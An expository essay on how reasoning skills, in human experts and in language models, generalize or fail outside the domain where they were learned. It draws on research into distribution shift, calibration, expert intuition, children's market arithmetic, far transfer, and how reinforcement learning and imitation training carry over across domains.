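# How Reasoning Skill Fails Outside the Domain Where It Was Learned, and How to Tell

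## What it means for a reasoning skill to leave its domain

People and AI models learn to reason by practising on particular problems, and a reasoner who does well on those may do badly on others. Psychologists study this as transfer, the effect of learning one task on performance at another. Machine-learning researchers study it as generalization under distribution shift. Their research matters to anyone who has to act on someone else's conclusion, such as a hospital manager with a consultant's opinion on a rare illness or a lawyer with a model's analysis of an unfamiliar statute. The consultant and the model may both have excellent records, but the manager and the lawyer have to ask whether those records include cases like the current one.

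A reasoner may not be able to tell when a skill has left its domain, because a method can keep producing answers after the conditions that made it work are gone, and those answers may look no different.

An inference is a step from something known or assumed to a conclusion, as from a cough and a fever to an infection. A reasoning skill is a learned ability to make good inferences of some kind, and it works because the problems have regularities. A loan officer who judges corner shops well has learned links between stock, seasonal takings and repayment, even if she can't list them. The domain of her skill is the class of problems that share those links. Her training distribution is the range and frequency of the cases she learned from. A case is out-of-distribution if that training included few or no cases like it. Such a case can still be inside the domain. If she has never lent to a florist,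 but the florist's finances follow the same links, her judgment will probably hold up.

The definition should include how often a setting appeared in training, because a little exposure can be no better than none. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on arithmetic word problems that could put the same calculation in different story settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. A later round of training drew equally on a common setting and a rare one. The models' skill carried over to the rare setting only if the first round had included enough very simple examples of it. A 0.1% share had no effect, but 1% was enough even for problems that needed twenty operations.

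### Two ways for conditions to change

Covariate shift is a change in which cases arise, while the right answer to each case stays the same. For example, a driver who learned in dry daylight may have to drive at night in the rain. The right way to take a wet bend in the dark hasn't changed, but she has never had to do it before. In concept shift, the cases look the same as before but the right answer changes, as when a driver from London is on an empty road outside Paris that looks like one at home but must drive on the right instead of the left.

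In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Time Series* (2025), covariate shift changes P(X), the distribution of cases, but not P(Y|X), the distribution of right answers given the case. Concept shift does the reverse. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives a machine example of each: a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night, and a classifier whose category boundaries change because of new knowledge. Usage varies, and *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) uses "concept shift" only for the appearance of new categories.

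Under covariate shift, the old skill may still be right, and practice on a wider range of problems would help. Under concept shift, more practice of the old kind only strengthens the wrong habit, so the reasoner needs feedback from the new conditions.

The two kinds of shift often occur together, and then it can be impossible to separate them. Chen and Xia (2026) prove a version of this in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*. One standard measure of concept shift averages the gap |f_S(x) − f_T(x)| over new cases x, where f_S(x) is the right answer under the old conditions and f_T(x) is the right answer under the new ones. If the old conditions never produced anything like x, f_S(x) has no fixed value there, and the average can come out as anything. Chen and Xia instead pair new cases with old ones so that the total distance between partners is small, adding a mathematical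 penalty that guarantees a single best pairing. They then compare the right answers within each pair. A human judge facing a case without precedent is in much the same position. The record can't show whether the rules have changed for that case, but the judge can check how close the nearest precedents are and whether their answers still hold.

### Where the boundary of a domain runs

Subject labels such as "cardiology" or "chemistry" are a poor guide to where a reasoning skill's domain ends. The best measurements of this come from materials science. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 700 tests, all out-of-distribution by label, in which a model had to predict properties of materials from a group absent from its training, such as compounds containing magnesium or crystals with a given symmetry.

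Most of the tests that removed a single element were easy. On one large database, the best model scored above 0.95, where 1 is perfect, in 85% of them. The bad failures were concentrated in a few nonmetals, above all hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. To find out why, Li and colleagues looked at where each test material fell in the model's internal description of materials, and whether the training data had covered that region. About 76% of the magnesium compounds lay in covered regions. For oxygen, 87% lay outside them, and the model's score on those was close to zero. Other researchers had offered a test on structures with five or more elements as evidence of a new ability to generalize, but 92% of those structures lay in covered regions. Distance from the covered regions predicts error only on average, not for individual materials.

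Whether a problem lies outside a reasoner's domain also depends on how the reasoner represents it. A language model that read text descriptions of crystals did worst in most of the element tests, though it did well on ordinary ones. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because of how the models represent atoms. The other models use properties such as electronegativity and position in the periodic table, so an element missing from the training data still resembles some that were included. The language model treats a chemical symbol as just another piece of text, and a new one may resemble nothing it has seen. More training data did not always help with missing elements. When the training set without hydrogen grew from ten thousand structures to a million, one model's error on hydrogen compounds rose fivefold.

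The boundary of a domain can also fall within a single subject, such as arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues distinguish breadth, which is the same calculation in a new story, from depth, which is a longer chain of the same operations. After a first round of training on arithmetic problems of two to ten operations, their models almost never solved problems of fifteen to twenty.

Psychologists call transfer near if the two tasks are alike and far if they are not, but they rely on subject labels more than these results justify. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, give the examples of studying algebra to get better at geometry (near) and studying algebra to get better at Chinese (far), and acknowledge that some cases are ambiguous. Their evidence that near and far transfer differ is strong for the kinds of training it covers. They pooled 14 meta-analyses, with nearly 22,000 participants,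 of programmes meant to raise general mental ability, including memory exercises, video games, and music and chess lessons. Near transfer remained after controlling for placebo effects. Far transfer averaged 0.12 standard deviations before correction and zero afterwards.

An earlier review, *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), had called any single figure for far transfer misguided, because tasks can differ along nine dimensions and the evidence for transfer is substantial under some conditions. Gobet and Sala tested that sort of objection by looking for real variation between types of programme, and found practically none. A single figure therefore seems fair for brain training, but it is much less informative about a specialist facing a problem that looks new but follows familiar regularities, which is the case a judge will usually have to deal with.

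### How a language model comes to reason

A language model is trained in stages, each with its own training distribution. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which publishes every stage of its models' training, reports using up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining, then 100 billion more chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge.

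Supervised fine-tuning comes next, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the objective as raising the probability that the model assigns to an expert's reasoning and final answer, given the question. The Olmo models for step-by-step reasoning then went through preference tuning, which uses pairs of better and worse responses, and finally reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

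*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training in which a program checks the model's answer and gives a fixed reward if it is right and nothing if it is wrong. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how this works at scale. The model writes sixteen answers to each question, and a rule compares each final number with the known solution, or a compiler runs the code against test cases. Each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward depends on the result and the format, not on the quality of the reasoning in between. It therefore also reinforces shortcuts, which are rules that give right answers on the training distribution for reasons that do not hold beyond it.

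Training can produce large gains that stay within one domain. DeepSeek's first model of this type, trained by reinforcement learning without any fine-tuning on worked examples, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on a mathematics competition. It remained limited at writing and open-ended questions, which *DeepSeek-R1* attributes to the narrow focus of the training. The company's next version added fine-tuning on other material and a second round of reinforcement learning, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) observes that leading open models now commonly alternate fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate specialist models for mathematics, code and other fields, then teaching a single model to match more than ten of them. Where no simple rule could check an answer, a model graded it against a written rubric.

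A model has read about nearly everything but has had graded practice in reasoning about fewer subjects. Its fluency comes largely from the reading, so it will write as smoothly about tax law as about algebra, whatever the graded practice covered. The breadth of the reading also makes it hard to say what counts as out-of-distribution for such a model, as both *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) and *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) acknowledge. *At the Edge of Understanding* had to construct a clear case. It planned a model that would learn only from machine-written children's stories without spelling mistakes, and then put typos in the test stories.

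### How a good average can hide the problem

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) explains that if a model is perfectly calibrated, about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy, when the difference is positive. Both are averages over a set of cases, so the choice of cases can change them greatly.

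Suppose a reasoner gets 95% of familiar cases and 60% of unfamiliar ones right, and states 90% confidence in every answer. One case in ten is unfamiliar.

| Cases | Share of all cases | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 90% | 95% | 90% | −5 points |
| Unfamiliar | 10% | 60% | 90% | +30 points |
| All | 100% | 91.5% | 90% | −1.5 points |

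Overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%, so across the whole record the reasoner's stated confidence of 90% looks slightly too low. On the unfamiliar cases, however, it is 30 points too high. Those cases are a tenth of the total but produce 4 of the 8.5 errors in every hundred answers. The average also depends on the mix of cases. If half were unfamiliar, the same reasoner's accuracy would fall to 77.5%, and the stated 90% would be 12.5 points too high.

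Gaps of this sort also appear in real data, though they are smaller in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026), where a standard prediction model's overconfidence ranged from 1.7 to 11.6 points across groups of respondents divided by ethnicity and education. The natural response is to require calibration within each group as well as overall, which researchers call multicalibration. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a score for a model's answers that users can trust, on average, across medical questions in particular. But *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) guarantees calibration only for groups that a learner could identify efficiently from the available data, and those data are thinnest for unfamiliar cases.

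A judge therefore has to gather evidence about the particular case, and it makes sense to begin with what one can learn before looking at the conclusion:

1. Find out how the reasoner acquired the skill: on which cases, and with what feedback when an answer was wrong.
2. Work out how the familiar method would go wrong on a problem like this one, and look for signs of it in the reasoning.
3. Test the reasoner on altered versions of familiar problems, and on unfamiliar problems whose answers are already known.
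4. Ask how confident the reasoner is, and give the reply only as much weight as its calibration on similar cases has earned.
5. Estimate how far the case lies from the training distribution.
6. Check the conclusion by a route that does not rely on the same method.
7. Decide whether to rely on the conclusion or pass the case to someone else, given what a mistake would cost and what a delay would.

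## Finding out how a person's skill was formed

Experience builds skill only under certain conditions. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) names two: the environment must contain reliable cues, and the expert must have had an adequate opportunity to learn them. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgments go wrong, while Gary Klein had studied professionals who decide well under pressure. They had expected to disagree, but both accepted a definition of skilled intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back stored information that supplies the answer. Both conditions are necessary because an expert can't recognise a situation without reliable cues and a chance to learn them.

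### Reliable cues and the chance to learn them

An environment is valid if it has stable links between observable cues and outcomes. There are probably early signs that a burning building will collapse, or that a newborn has a dangerous infection. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in neonatal intensive care who could detect such infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not say how they did it. Researchers asked them about particular incidents and identified the cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a nurse who had learned on an adult ward might well have taken them as evidence that the baby was not infected.

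By contrast, decades of watching share prices teach a broker very little about what to buy, because prices already reflect any public information about which shares are about to rise. Kahneman and Klein put long-term political forecasting in the same category, because a fifteen-year study by Philip Tetlock found that experienced experts did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. An environment can be valid and still uncertain, as in poker, where good players learn to recognise favourable bets even though they lose many hands.

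The opportunity to learn consists of long practice with quick, clear feedback. Firefighting generally offers this, but even a skilled crew may never have seen a fire in a skyscraper with damaged heat shielding around its supports. The building may well give warning signs, but such a crew has had no chance to learn them.

A person can meet both conditions and still lack skill, so the conditions are better for ruling skill out than for confirming it. Kahneman and Klein expect anyone with enough talent to develop skill eventually, given valid cues and good feedback. But they also mention baseball scouts and managers, who, despite ample opportunity to learn, gave too much weight to a player's looks and overlooked more important variables.

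People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called an environment "wicked" if it tends to produce wrong intuitions. His best example, which Kahneman and Klein retell, is an early twentieth-century physician with an apparent gift for predicting typhoid. When he sensed that a patient was about to develop the disease, he checked by feeling the patient's tongue. He did not wash his hands between patients, so he was giving them typhoid himself. Anyone who looked only at how often his predictions came true would have thought him an outstanding diagnostician. Less dramatic cases are common. For example, an employer rarely finds out how a rejected applicant would have done in the job.

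When it isn't obvious whether an environment is valid, comparing professionals' judgments with simple formulas can help. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared professionals' judgments with mechanical predictions. The formulas were more accurate in 63 studies and the professionals in 8, with no difference in the other 65. The cues in these tasks were mostly weak, and a formula applies weak cues consistently, whereas people often judge the same case differently on different days. Kahneman and Klein therefore don't take the results as evidence that professionals are incompetent. If a formula based on a few variables beats practitioners at some task, though, a judge has good reason to discount their intuitions about it.

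Unlike professional reputation, this comparison can show whether the best members of a profession are good at a task. Researchers who study experts in the field often identify them by asking colleagues who the best practitioners are. That separates stronger practitioners from weaker ones, but colleagues can name a best practitioner even when nobody in the profession does the task well.

### One job, several skills

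In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau reviewed the evidence on which professions develop real expertise. Kahneman and Klein report that he found it in livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and insurance analysts, among others. Experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts performed poorly. The professions that did well tended to have predictable outcomes and good feedback, and to deal with things that don't change while the expert examines them.

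Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists, because they were skilled at some parts of their work and not at others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. An auditor may be expert at checking accounts receivable but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will prosper, but judging whether its shares are underpriced is a different skill.

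Professionals often learn the results of some parts of their job sooner than others. A psychotherapist may see within minutes how a patient responds to a remark, but learns late, if ever, how the patient is doing years afterwards. The quick feedback on short-term judgments builds confidence that then spreads to long-term ones. Kahneman and Klein add that engineers, logistics specialists and weather forecasters typically decline questions outside their competence, which they connect with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error.

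Even chess divides into separate skills, although Kahneman and Klein offer it as one of the few activities in which a master never meets a truly new challenge. In *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2009) tested expert players who specialised in different openings, the standard sequences of first moves. Each player had to remember positions and solve problems, some from openings they specialised in and some from openings they didn't. On familiar openings, the players performed about as well as players one standard deviation above them in general skill. They also followed fewer lines of play on these openings, and looked further ahead, than they did on unfamiliar ones.

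These players were still experts outside the openings they specialised in, so they lost only part of their skill. But anyone who judged them by their general ratings would expect too much of them in unfamiliar positions and too little in familiar ones. Judging experts by their overall standing in a profession leads to the same errors.

### Arithmetic in the market and in school

Even arithmetic skill can divide up like this, though the cost of 800 grams of potatoes is the same sum at a market stall and in a classroom. In *Children’s arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) tested 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi and compared them with 471 schoolchildren who had no experience of selling. Most of the working children also attended school.

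In Kolkata, researchers posed as customers and bought unusual quantities of two goods from children. A child might have to price 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15 rupees, add the 16 and 21 rupees, and give change from a 200-rupee note. In each of three purchases, at least 95% of the 201 children gave the right total within two tries, mostly in their heads. When the researchers gave them standard school problems, only 54% could subtract one two-digit number from another, and 32% could divide a three-digit number by a single digit, although just 13% had left school before the end of the year that covers division. Reading such problems aloud did not help, and only 3% solved a spoken division problem.

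In Delhi, the researchers tested both groups. The schoolchildren sold plastic goods in a pretend shop, because they had no stalls of their own.

| Task | Working children correct | Schoolchildren correct |
|---|---|---|
| Selling two goods (real stall, or pretend shop with paper and no time limit) | 96–99% | 51–69% |
| Selling two goods, later study (real stall, or timed pretend shop without paper) | 85% | 10% |
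| Imaginary sales, paper allowed | 76% | 96% |
| Written division | 15% | 56% |
| Spoken subtraction and division, with no story | 45% | 59% |
| Word problem about a trip to the market, no paper | 36% | 1% |

The word problem was meant to be fair to both groups, since its form was familiar from school and its content from the market. In it, a boy goes shopping with 200 rupees. Peas cost 100 rupees a kilogram and tomatoes cost 90. He buys 450 grams of peas for 45 rupees and 200 grams of tomatoes for 18, and the child has to work out that 137 rupees remain. Working children who were still at school did almost twice as well on abstract problems as those who had left, but no better on this word problem.

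The two groups calculated in different ways. Many working children broke hard problems into easier ones, turning 11 × 43 into 10 × 43 plus 43. The schoolchildren relied on written methods, which many had only half learned. On average, each wrote down 102 numbers and 22 operations, and some worked out 24 × 8 by adding eight 24s. With paper and enough time, they could complete the imaginary sales this way, but it would have been far too slow at a stall.

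Banerjee and colleagues also found that the working children became less accurate as problems became less like their daily work. With their own goods at their own prices, 96% found the right amount. A new price reduced this to 88%, a second product to 69%, and two products sold in an unfamiliar way, such as by the piece instead of by weight, to 61%. The share of children using pen and paper rose from 4% on a sale of their own goods to 58% on sums with no story. The researchers' main explanation is that unfamiliar problems led the children to abandon a method they had mastered and use school procedures they had not mastered.

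They tested several other explanations:

- **Memory.** The children might have known common prices by heart, but the customers asked for unusual quantities, and most children also coped with new prices.
- **Help.** In Delhi, one child used a calculator and 2% got help from someone at the stall.
- **Motivation.** Paying a random half of the working children for each right answer made no difference. Nor did offering gifts to schoolchildren.
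- **Nerves.** Some working children got the market problems first, to put them at ease. They reported less stress but were no better at subtraction.
- **Hints.** Suggesting that a child round the numbers, or imagine the sum as a sale, did not improve accuracy.

The comparison between the groups is still limited because nobody assigned children to market work at random, and the working children had on average a full grade less schooling. The division result may also exaggerate the effect of the setting, because a sale requires multiplication, addition and subtraction but not division. On addition and multiplication problems that used the same numbers, the working children's scores differed only modestly, at 72% with a concrete story and 64% without one. About half of them failed the school version of subtraction, which is harder to attribute to a lack of practice because they subtracted every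 time they gave change.

### The debate over far transfer

The common-elements theory holds that practice at one task helps with another only to the extent that the two share components. It is the classic argument against expecting a clever or well-trained person to reason well about almost anything. In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (1901), Thorndike and Woodworth had people practise marking every word on a page that contained both *e* and *s* until they were much faster, and tested them on marking words before and after. They concluded from an experiment with six people that practice spread only where the tasks had identical elements, and that improvement at one task could even harm performance on a similar one. This was a small basis for a theory meant to cover chess and reasoning as well as spotting letters.

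Much larger studies now support it for one kind of training. Chess players score about half a standard deviation above other people on tests of cognitive ability, which has encouraged schools to teach chess in the hope of making children cleverer. But clever children may be more likely to take up chess and stick with it. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) pooled experiments that gave children lessons in chess or music, or exercises for working memory, the capacity to hold and use information over a few seconds.

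The benefits depended on what the comparison group did. Music lessons appeared to raise other abilities and school results by 0.25 standard deviations when the comparison group did nothing special, but by only 0.03 when it did another activity, which could create similar excitement and expectations. For working-memory exercises, the gains were 0.18 and 0.05. Those exercises also improved performance on other memory tasks by about 0.45 standard deviations against either kind of comparison group. Chess lessons showed the largest overall gain, 0.34, but only one chess study compared them with another activity, and it found a minimal effect.

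Gobet and Sala's later pooled analysis, which put far transfer at zero after corrections, has met objections. One rival analysis found that the type of comparison group made no meaningful difference. Gobet and Sala reply that the rival analysis counted some studies more than once, mixed near with far transfer, and treated undemanding activities as proper comparisons. They cite a laboratory in Padua that reported unusually large benefits from memory training in older adults, but whose comparison groups often just filled in questionnaires about their lives. Another study compared the same training with a demanding visual task and found no far transfer.

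Other researchers argue that some people can benefit even when the average effect is zero. Gobet and Sala answer that memory exercises or music lessons would then have to make other people worse, which is hard to believe. Their answer seems right, given how little the results varied.

All these programmes tried to strengthen a general capacity by exercising it. The evidence for teaching people a general principle is much better. In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) gave adults and high-school students a lesson of about 25 minutes on the law of large numbers, the principle that a larger random sample is a better guide to the whole population. Some read an explanation and watched the experimenter draw coloured gumballs from an urn, others studied three worked examples, and a third group did both. The test problems covered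 obvious games of chance, measurable matters such as sport and car repairs, and matters of opinion such as choosing a college.

People without training used statistical ideas in 42% of their answers, and people with both kinds of training in 64%. Training also improved the quality of the statistical answers. A one-sentence reminder of the law had almost no effect, so the training did more than remind people of a rule they already knew. The worked examples dealt only with measurable matters, but they helped just as much with the other two kinds of problem. A second experiment varied the subject of the examples and again found that people did no better on the subject they had trained on than on others.

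The main difficulty was noticing that the principle applied. Fong and colleagues asked people why a diner who has a superb first meal at a restaurant is usually disappointed the next time. Only 5% of students without statistics courses suggested that the first meal might have been lucky. When the diner had chosen the dish by dropping a pencil on a menu he could not read, 50% suggested luck. Without that clue, 80% of scientists with extensive statistical training gave a statistical answer, although they may also have differed from the students in general ability.

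The researchers tested whether the benefit extended outside the classroom by telephoning men taking an introductory statistics course and pretending to run a survey about sport. They asked why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse in his second season. In the first week of the course, 16% gave a statistical explanation, and in the last week 37% of a different group did. Answers to a question about early-season batting averages improved similarly, but answers to two other questions did not improve, and the researchers could not explain why.

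They are careful about how far these results extend, because in the laboratory the test came straight after the lesson, the subject categories were very broad, and some untrained people already answered the problems statistically. On three problems where the sample was already large enough, trained people were also somewhat more likely than untrained people to complain that it was too small (about 16%, against 10%). Much longer training can also have general effects. In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett studied graduate students in law, medicine, psychology and chemistry, and found large effects from medical and psychological training.

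A third kind of evidence comes from skills used in many school subjects. In *Mapping the Mechanisms of Interdisciplinary Learning Transfer from Reading to Math Achievement*, Gilbert and Kim (2026) analysed a trial that randomly assigned 30 American schools either to teach a reading programme based on science and social studies or to carry on as usual. Treatment schools taught the programme for three years, and because of the pandemic the other schools also received the third year. Fourteen months after the programme ended, children from the treatment schools scored 0.14 standard deviations higher in mathematics. Gilbert and Kim estimate that better reading accounted for about half of this gain, but that estimate would be too high if some unmeasured ability had improved both subjects.

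The state mathematics test consisted mostly of word problems, which makes the result less surprising. Gilbert and Kim acknowledge that one could call this near transfer, since the children were reading in both subjects. In one experiment they cite, teaching reading comprehension raised scores on mathematical word problems by about half a standard deviation. They also cite positive findings on far transfer from computer programming, music, executive function (the control of attention and behaviour) and schooling in general, along with several negative findings, including on music.

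The common-elements theory can explain most of these results. The law of large numbers applies to both gumballs and restaurants, and stories and word problems both have to be read. But the theory can explain almost any result if one identifies the common elements after seeing it. The market study also shows that a shared structure in the subject matter is not enough; the shared element has to be part of how the person solves both problems. The children's way of splitting up 11 × 43 depends on the same base-ten number system as the procedures taught in school, yet skill at one gave them little help with the other.

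General intelligence, an elite education and success in another demanding field are therefore weak evidence of skill at a particular task. Training in a principle that the task requires is better evidence, provided the expert has shown that they can notice when the principle applies.

### What to ask about an expert's record

The hospital manager with a consultant's opinion on a rare illness could ask the following:

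1. **How many cases like this one has the consultant handled, and in what role?** Years in the profession don't answer this, and neither does a job title. Diagnosing the illness and predicting its course are separate tasks, so they need separate counts.
2. **Can anyone do this task well?** Published comparisons with simple formulas, or with less experienced doctors, may show whether the illness offers usable cues.
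3. **How did the consultant find out whether earlier judgments were right?** A laboratory result within days is worth more than an occasional letter years later. If patients usually went elsewhere, the consultant may never have learned of the mistakes.
4. **Could the consultant's own decisions have affected the apparent success rate?** Treatment can change the outcome that the doctor predicted, and a doctor who orders tests only for patients who look ill will not discover the cases that looked healthy.
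5. **Is the consultant using the usual method?** If the unusual case has forced a change of method, the record that matters is the one with the new method.
6. **If the opinion rests on a general principle, where else has the consultant applied it successfully?** Cases that nobody had labelled in advance as examples of the principle are the most informative.

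## Finding out how far a model's reasoning training carries over

To test how far reasoning training carries over, researchers can train one copy of a language model on mathematics alone, leave another copy unchanged, and test both on medicine or law. Apart from chance, any difference in their scores comes from the training. Without this comparison, a high score is harder to interpret, because the model may have had the ability before the training.

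### Gains inside and outside the training domains

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) has the broadest set of before-and-after comparisons. It compares 18 released models trained with reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics or code, with the versions their developers started from. The developers had disclosed their training data, so Hu and colleagues could sort 16 benchmarks (standard tests) into those inside and those outside each model's training domains. The benchmarks covered mathematics, programming and "knowledge-intensive" reasoning, which included medical, legal and financial questions and checking statements against tables.

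Across the 18 models, accuracy rose by an average of 2.87 percentage points inside the training domains and fell by an average of 3.19 points outside them. Both averages depend heavily on a few models. Outside their training domains, three models lost between 23 and 28 points, while the other fifteen gained an average of 1.3 points. Inside the training domains, two code models account for the whole average gain, and eight of the 18 models got worse. A more reliable result is that the change in accuracy was better inside the training domains than outside for 13 of the 18 models.

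The training recipe alone is not enough to predict transfer. Three of the models came from one project that trained models of different sizes on code. The smallest lost 6 points on code and gained 3 elsewhere. The middle one gained 30 points on code and lost 23 elsewhere, while the largest gained about 25 on each.

Because the released models differ in many ways, Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training changes), one each in mathematics, code and knowledge-intensive reasoning. Each copy was trained on 40,000 problems, with all other settings the same. The mathematics and code copies improved significantly in their own domains and got significantly worse outside them. The knowledge copy made no significant gain outside its domain overall.

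When they repeated the mathematics training with another learning algorithm, and then with another starting model, the gap between performance inside and outside mathematics stayed at about 5 points. However, the original model lost 1.8 points outside mathematics, while the alternative starting model gained 1.4. The gap widened during training until it levelled off after one pass through the data.

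Whether gains transferred depended on the kind of reasoning. Hu and colleagues call mathematics and code structured, because solutions follow definite logical steps in a precise notation. They call law, medicine and finance unstructured, because these fields require interpretation and often involve incomplete information. Among the released models, training on mathematics, code or both raised mathematics scores by 11.08 points and code scores by 5.82, but scores on knowledge-intensive tasks fell by 0.27. Training on code raised mathematics scores more (15.44 points) than code scores (9.49). In the controlled experiment, training on mathematics helped code more than training on code helped mathematics.

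Released models trained on unstructured problems gained 21.40 points on mathematics and 12.16 on code, more than they gained in their own domain. In the controlled experiment, the copy trained on knowledge problems also improved at mathematics, held steady on code, and got significantly worse at knowledge-intensive reasoning. Hu and colleagues suggest that unstructured reasoning includes structured reasoning. But a broader skill of that kind should have helped with the knowledge-intensive questions first.

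A better explanation for the decline may be that knowledge-intensive reasoning is not a single domain. After training on finance, one model's accuracy at checking statements against tables fell from 64% to 48%. It also did worse on medical and legal questions, although those results mean little. The answers on the medical test are yes, no or maybe, so guessing would score about 33%, but the model scored only 3.26% even before the finance training. Such a low score probably depends more on whether the model put its answer in the expected form than on whether it could reason about medicine.

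### Learning from its own answers or from a teacher's

Reinforcement learning trains a model on answers it wrote itself, while supervised fine-tuning often trains it to imitate answers from a stronger model. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 released models that were good at mathematics and found that most failed to carry their gains over to other domains. The models tuned by reinforcement learning consistently transferred better than those tuned by imitation, regardless of size or design.

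To check that the training method was responsible, Huan and colleagues trained two copies of a 14-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate a larger model's worked solutions, limited to those with correct final answers. The other learned by reinforcement, using only the correct answers to the problems. Each figure below is an average over four tests.

| Tests | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
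|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Other reasoning (science, code, planning, health care) | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Tasks needing little reasoning (conversation, common sense, following instructions, spotting invented content) | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

The gains from imitation did carry over to some reasoning tasks. Imitation raised the planning score from 10.7% to 68.6%, slightly above the result for reinforcement learning, but it lowered the code score from 29.7% to 21.9%. It did the most damage on tasks that needed little reasoning. The score for following instructions fell from 69% to 42%, and the score for spotting invented content fell from 36% to 2%, which again suggests that the model had stopped answering in the required form.

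Huan and colleagues measure transfer with an index that divides the average relative gain on other tasks by the average relative gain on mathematics and multiplies by 100. The index can mislead when the gain in mathematics is small, because dividing by a small number gives a large score. A third copy, which imitated solutions without extended reasoning, scored 742 for transfer to other reasoning, against 80 for the copy trained by reinforcement. The third copy's average in mathematics had risen only from 27.7% to 32.3%. A transfer score of this sort should be read alongside the accuracies behind it.

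The 2026 conference version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* adds further comparisons and refines the explanation, concluding that the important factor is training on-policy, meaning on the model's own outputs. On-policy training transferred better even when it used supervised learning instead of rewards.

A plausible reason is that a model was already fairly likely to write its own answers, so favouring the good ones requires only small changes. A teacher's answers have unfamiliar wording and habits, and learning to copy them can disturb how the model handles text unrelated to mathematics. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model's word probabilities less than imitation did. They also found that, on mathematics problems, reinforcement learning mainly affected logical connectives such as "But" and "So", while imitation affected many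 words irrelevant to the task.

The researchers also measured how far training had moved the model's internal activity, and reinforcement learning again moved it less. But this movement can't fully explain the differences in scores. On the tasks that needed little reasoning, the two main copies had moved almost equally far (36.9 and 38.2 on their scale), yet their average scores differed by 32 points.

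These results show more transfer from reinforcement learning than Hu and colleagues found, and the starting models probably explain much of the difference. Huan and colleagues started from a model fresh from pretraining, which scored 10% on questions about a conversation. Almost any practice at answering questions would help such a model on many tests. Hu and colleagues deliberately chose models that could already follow basic instructions, so those models had less to gain from such practice. Some of the transfer in the 14-billion-parameter model is therefore probably skill at taking tests, although its gains in science (from 43% to 58%) and code (from 30% to 41%) are harder to explain this way.

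Imitation can also produce useful transfer if the examples are well chosen. Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, had two 8-billion-parameter models imitate solutions to puzzles that contained no facts about the world. The puzzles came in three kinds:

- **Deduction:** find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula.
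- **Induction:** work out the pattern in a sequence of numbers and give the next one.
- **Abduction**, or inferring the most plausible explanation: reason backwards from a goal to the facts that could make it true.

Cao and colleagues then tested the models on problems in ordinary language, including detective stories, everyday explanations, logic exercises, and claims from Twitter and Wikipedia. Scores rose by up to 14.60 points. Training on deduction transferred best, even to the detective stories, which call for abduction. On those stories, the two models scored 26% and 45% after deduction training, against 21% and 39% after abduction training. The differences were smaller when averaged over all the realistic tasks. One model averaged 70.1% with deduction and 69.3% with abduction. Both figures are the best of eight combinations of teacher and training method, so they are somewhat inflated.

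Cao and colleagues' comparison of a Llama teacher and a Qwen teacher fits the on-policy explanation. The Qwen teacher solved 82% of the deduction puzzles and the Llama teacher only 33%, but the Llama student scored higher on realistic tasks after imitating the Llama teacher (58.7%) than after imitating the Qwen teacher (54.8%), presumably because the Llama teacher's writing was closer to the student's own. The researchers did not remove wrong solutions, so the student must have imitated many failed attempts, and it probably learned how to lay out an argument more than which steps were correct.

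### What pretraining contributes

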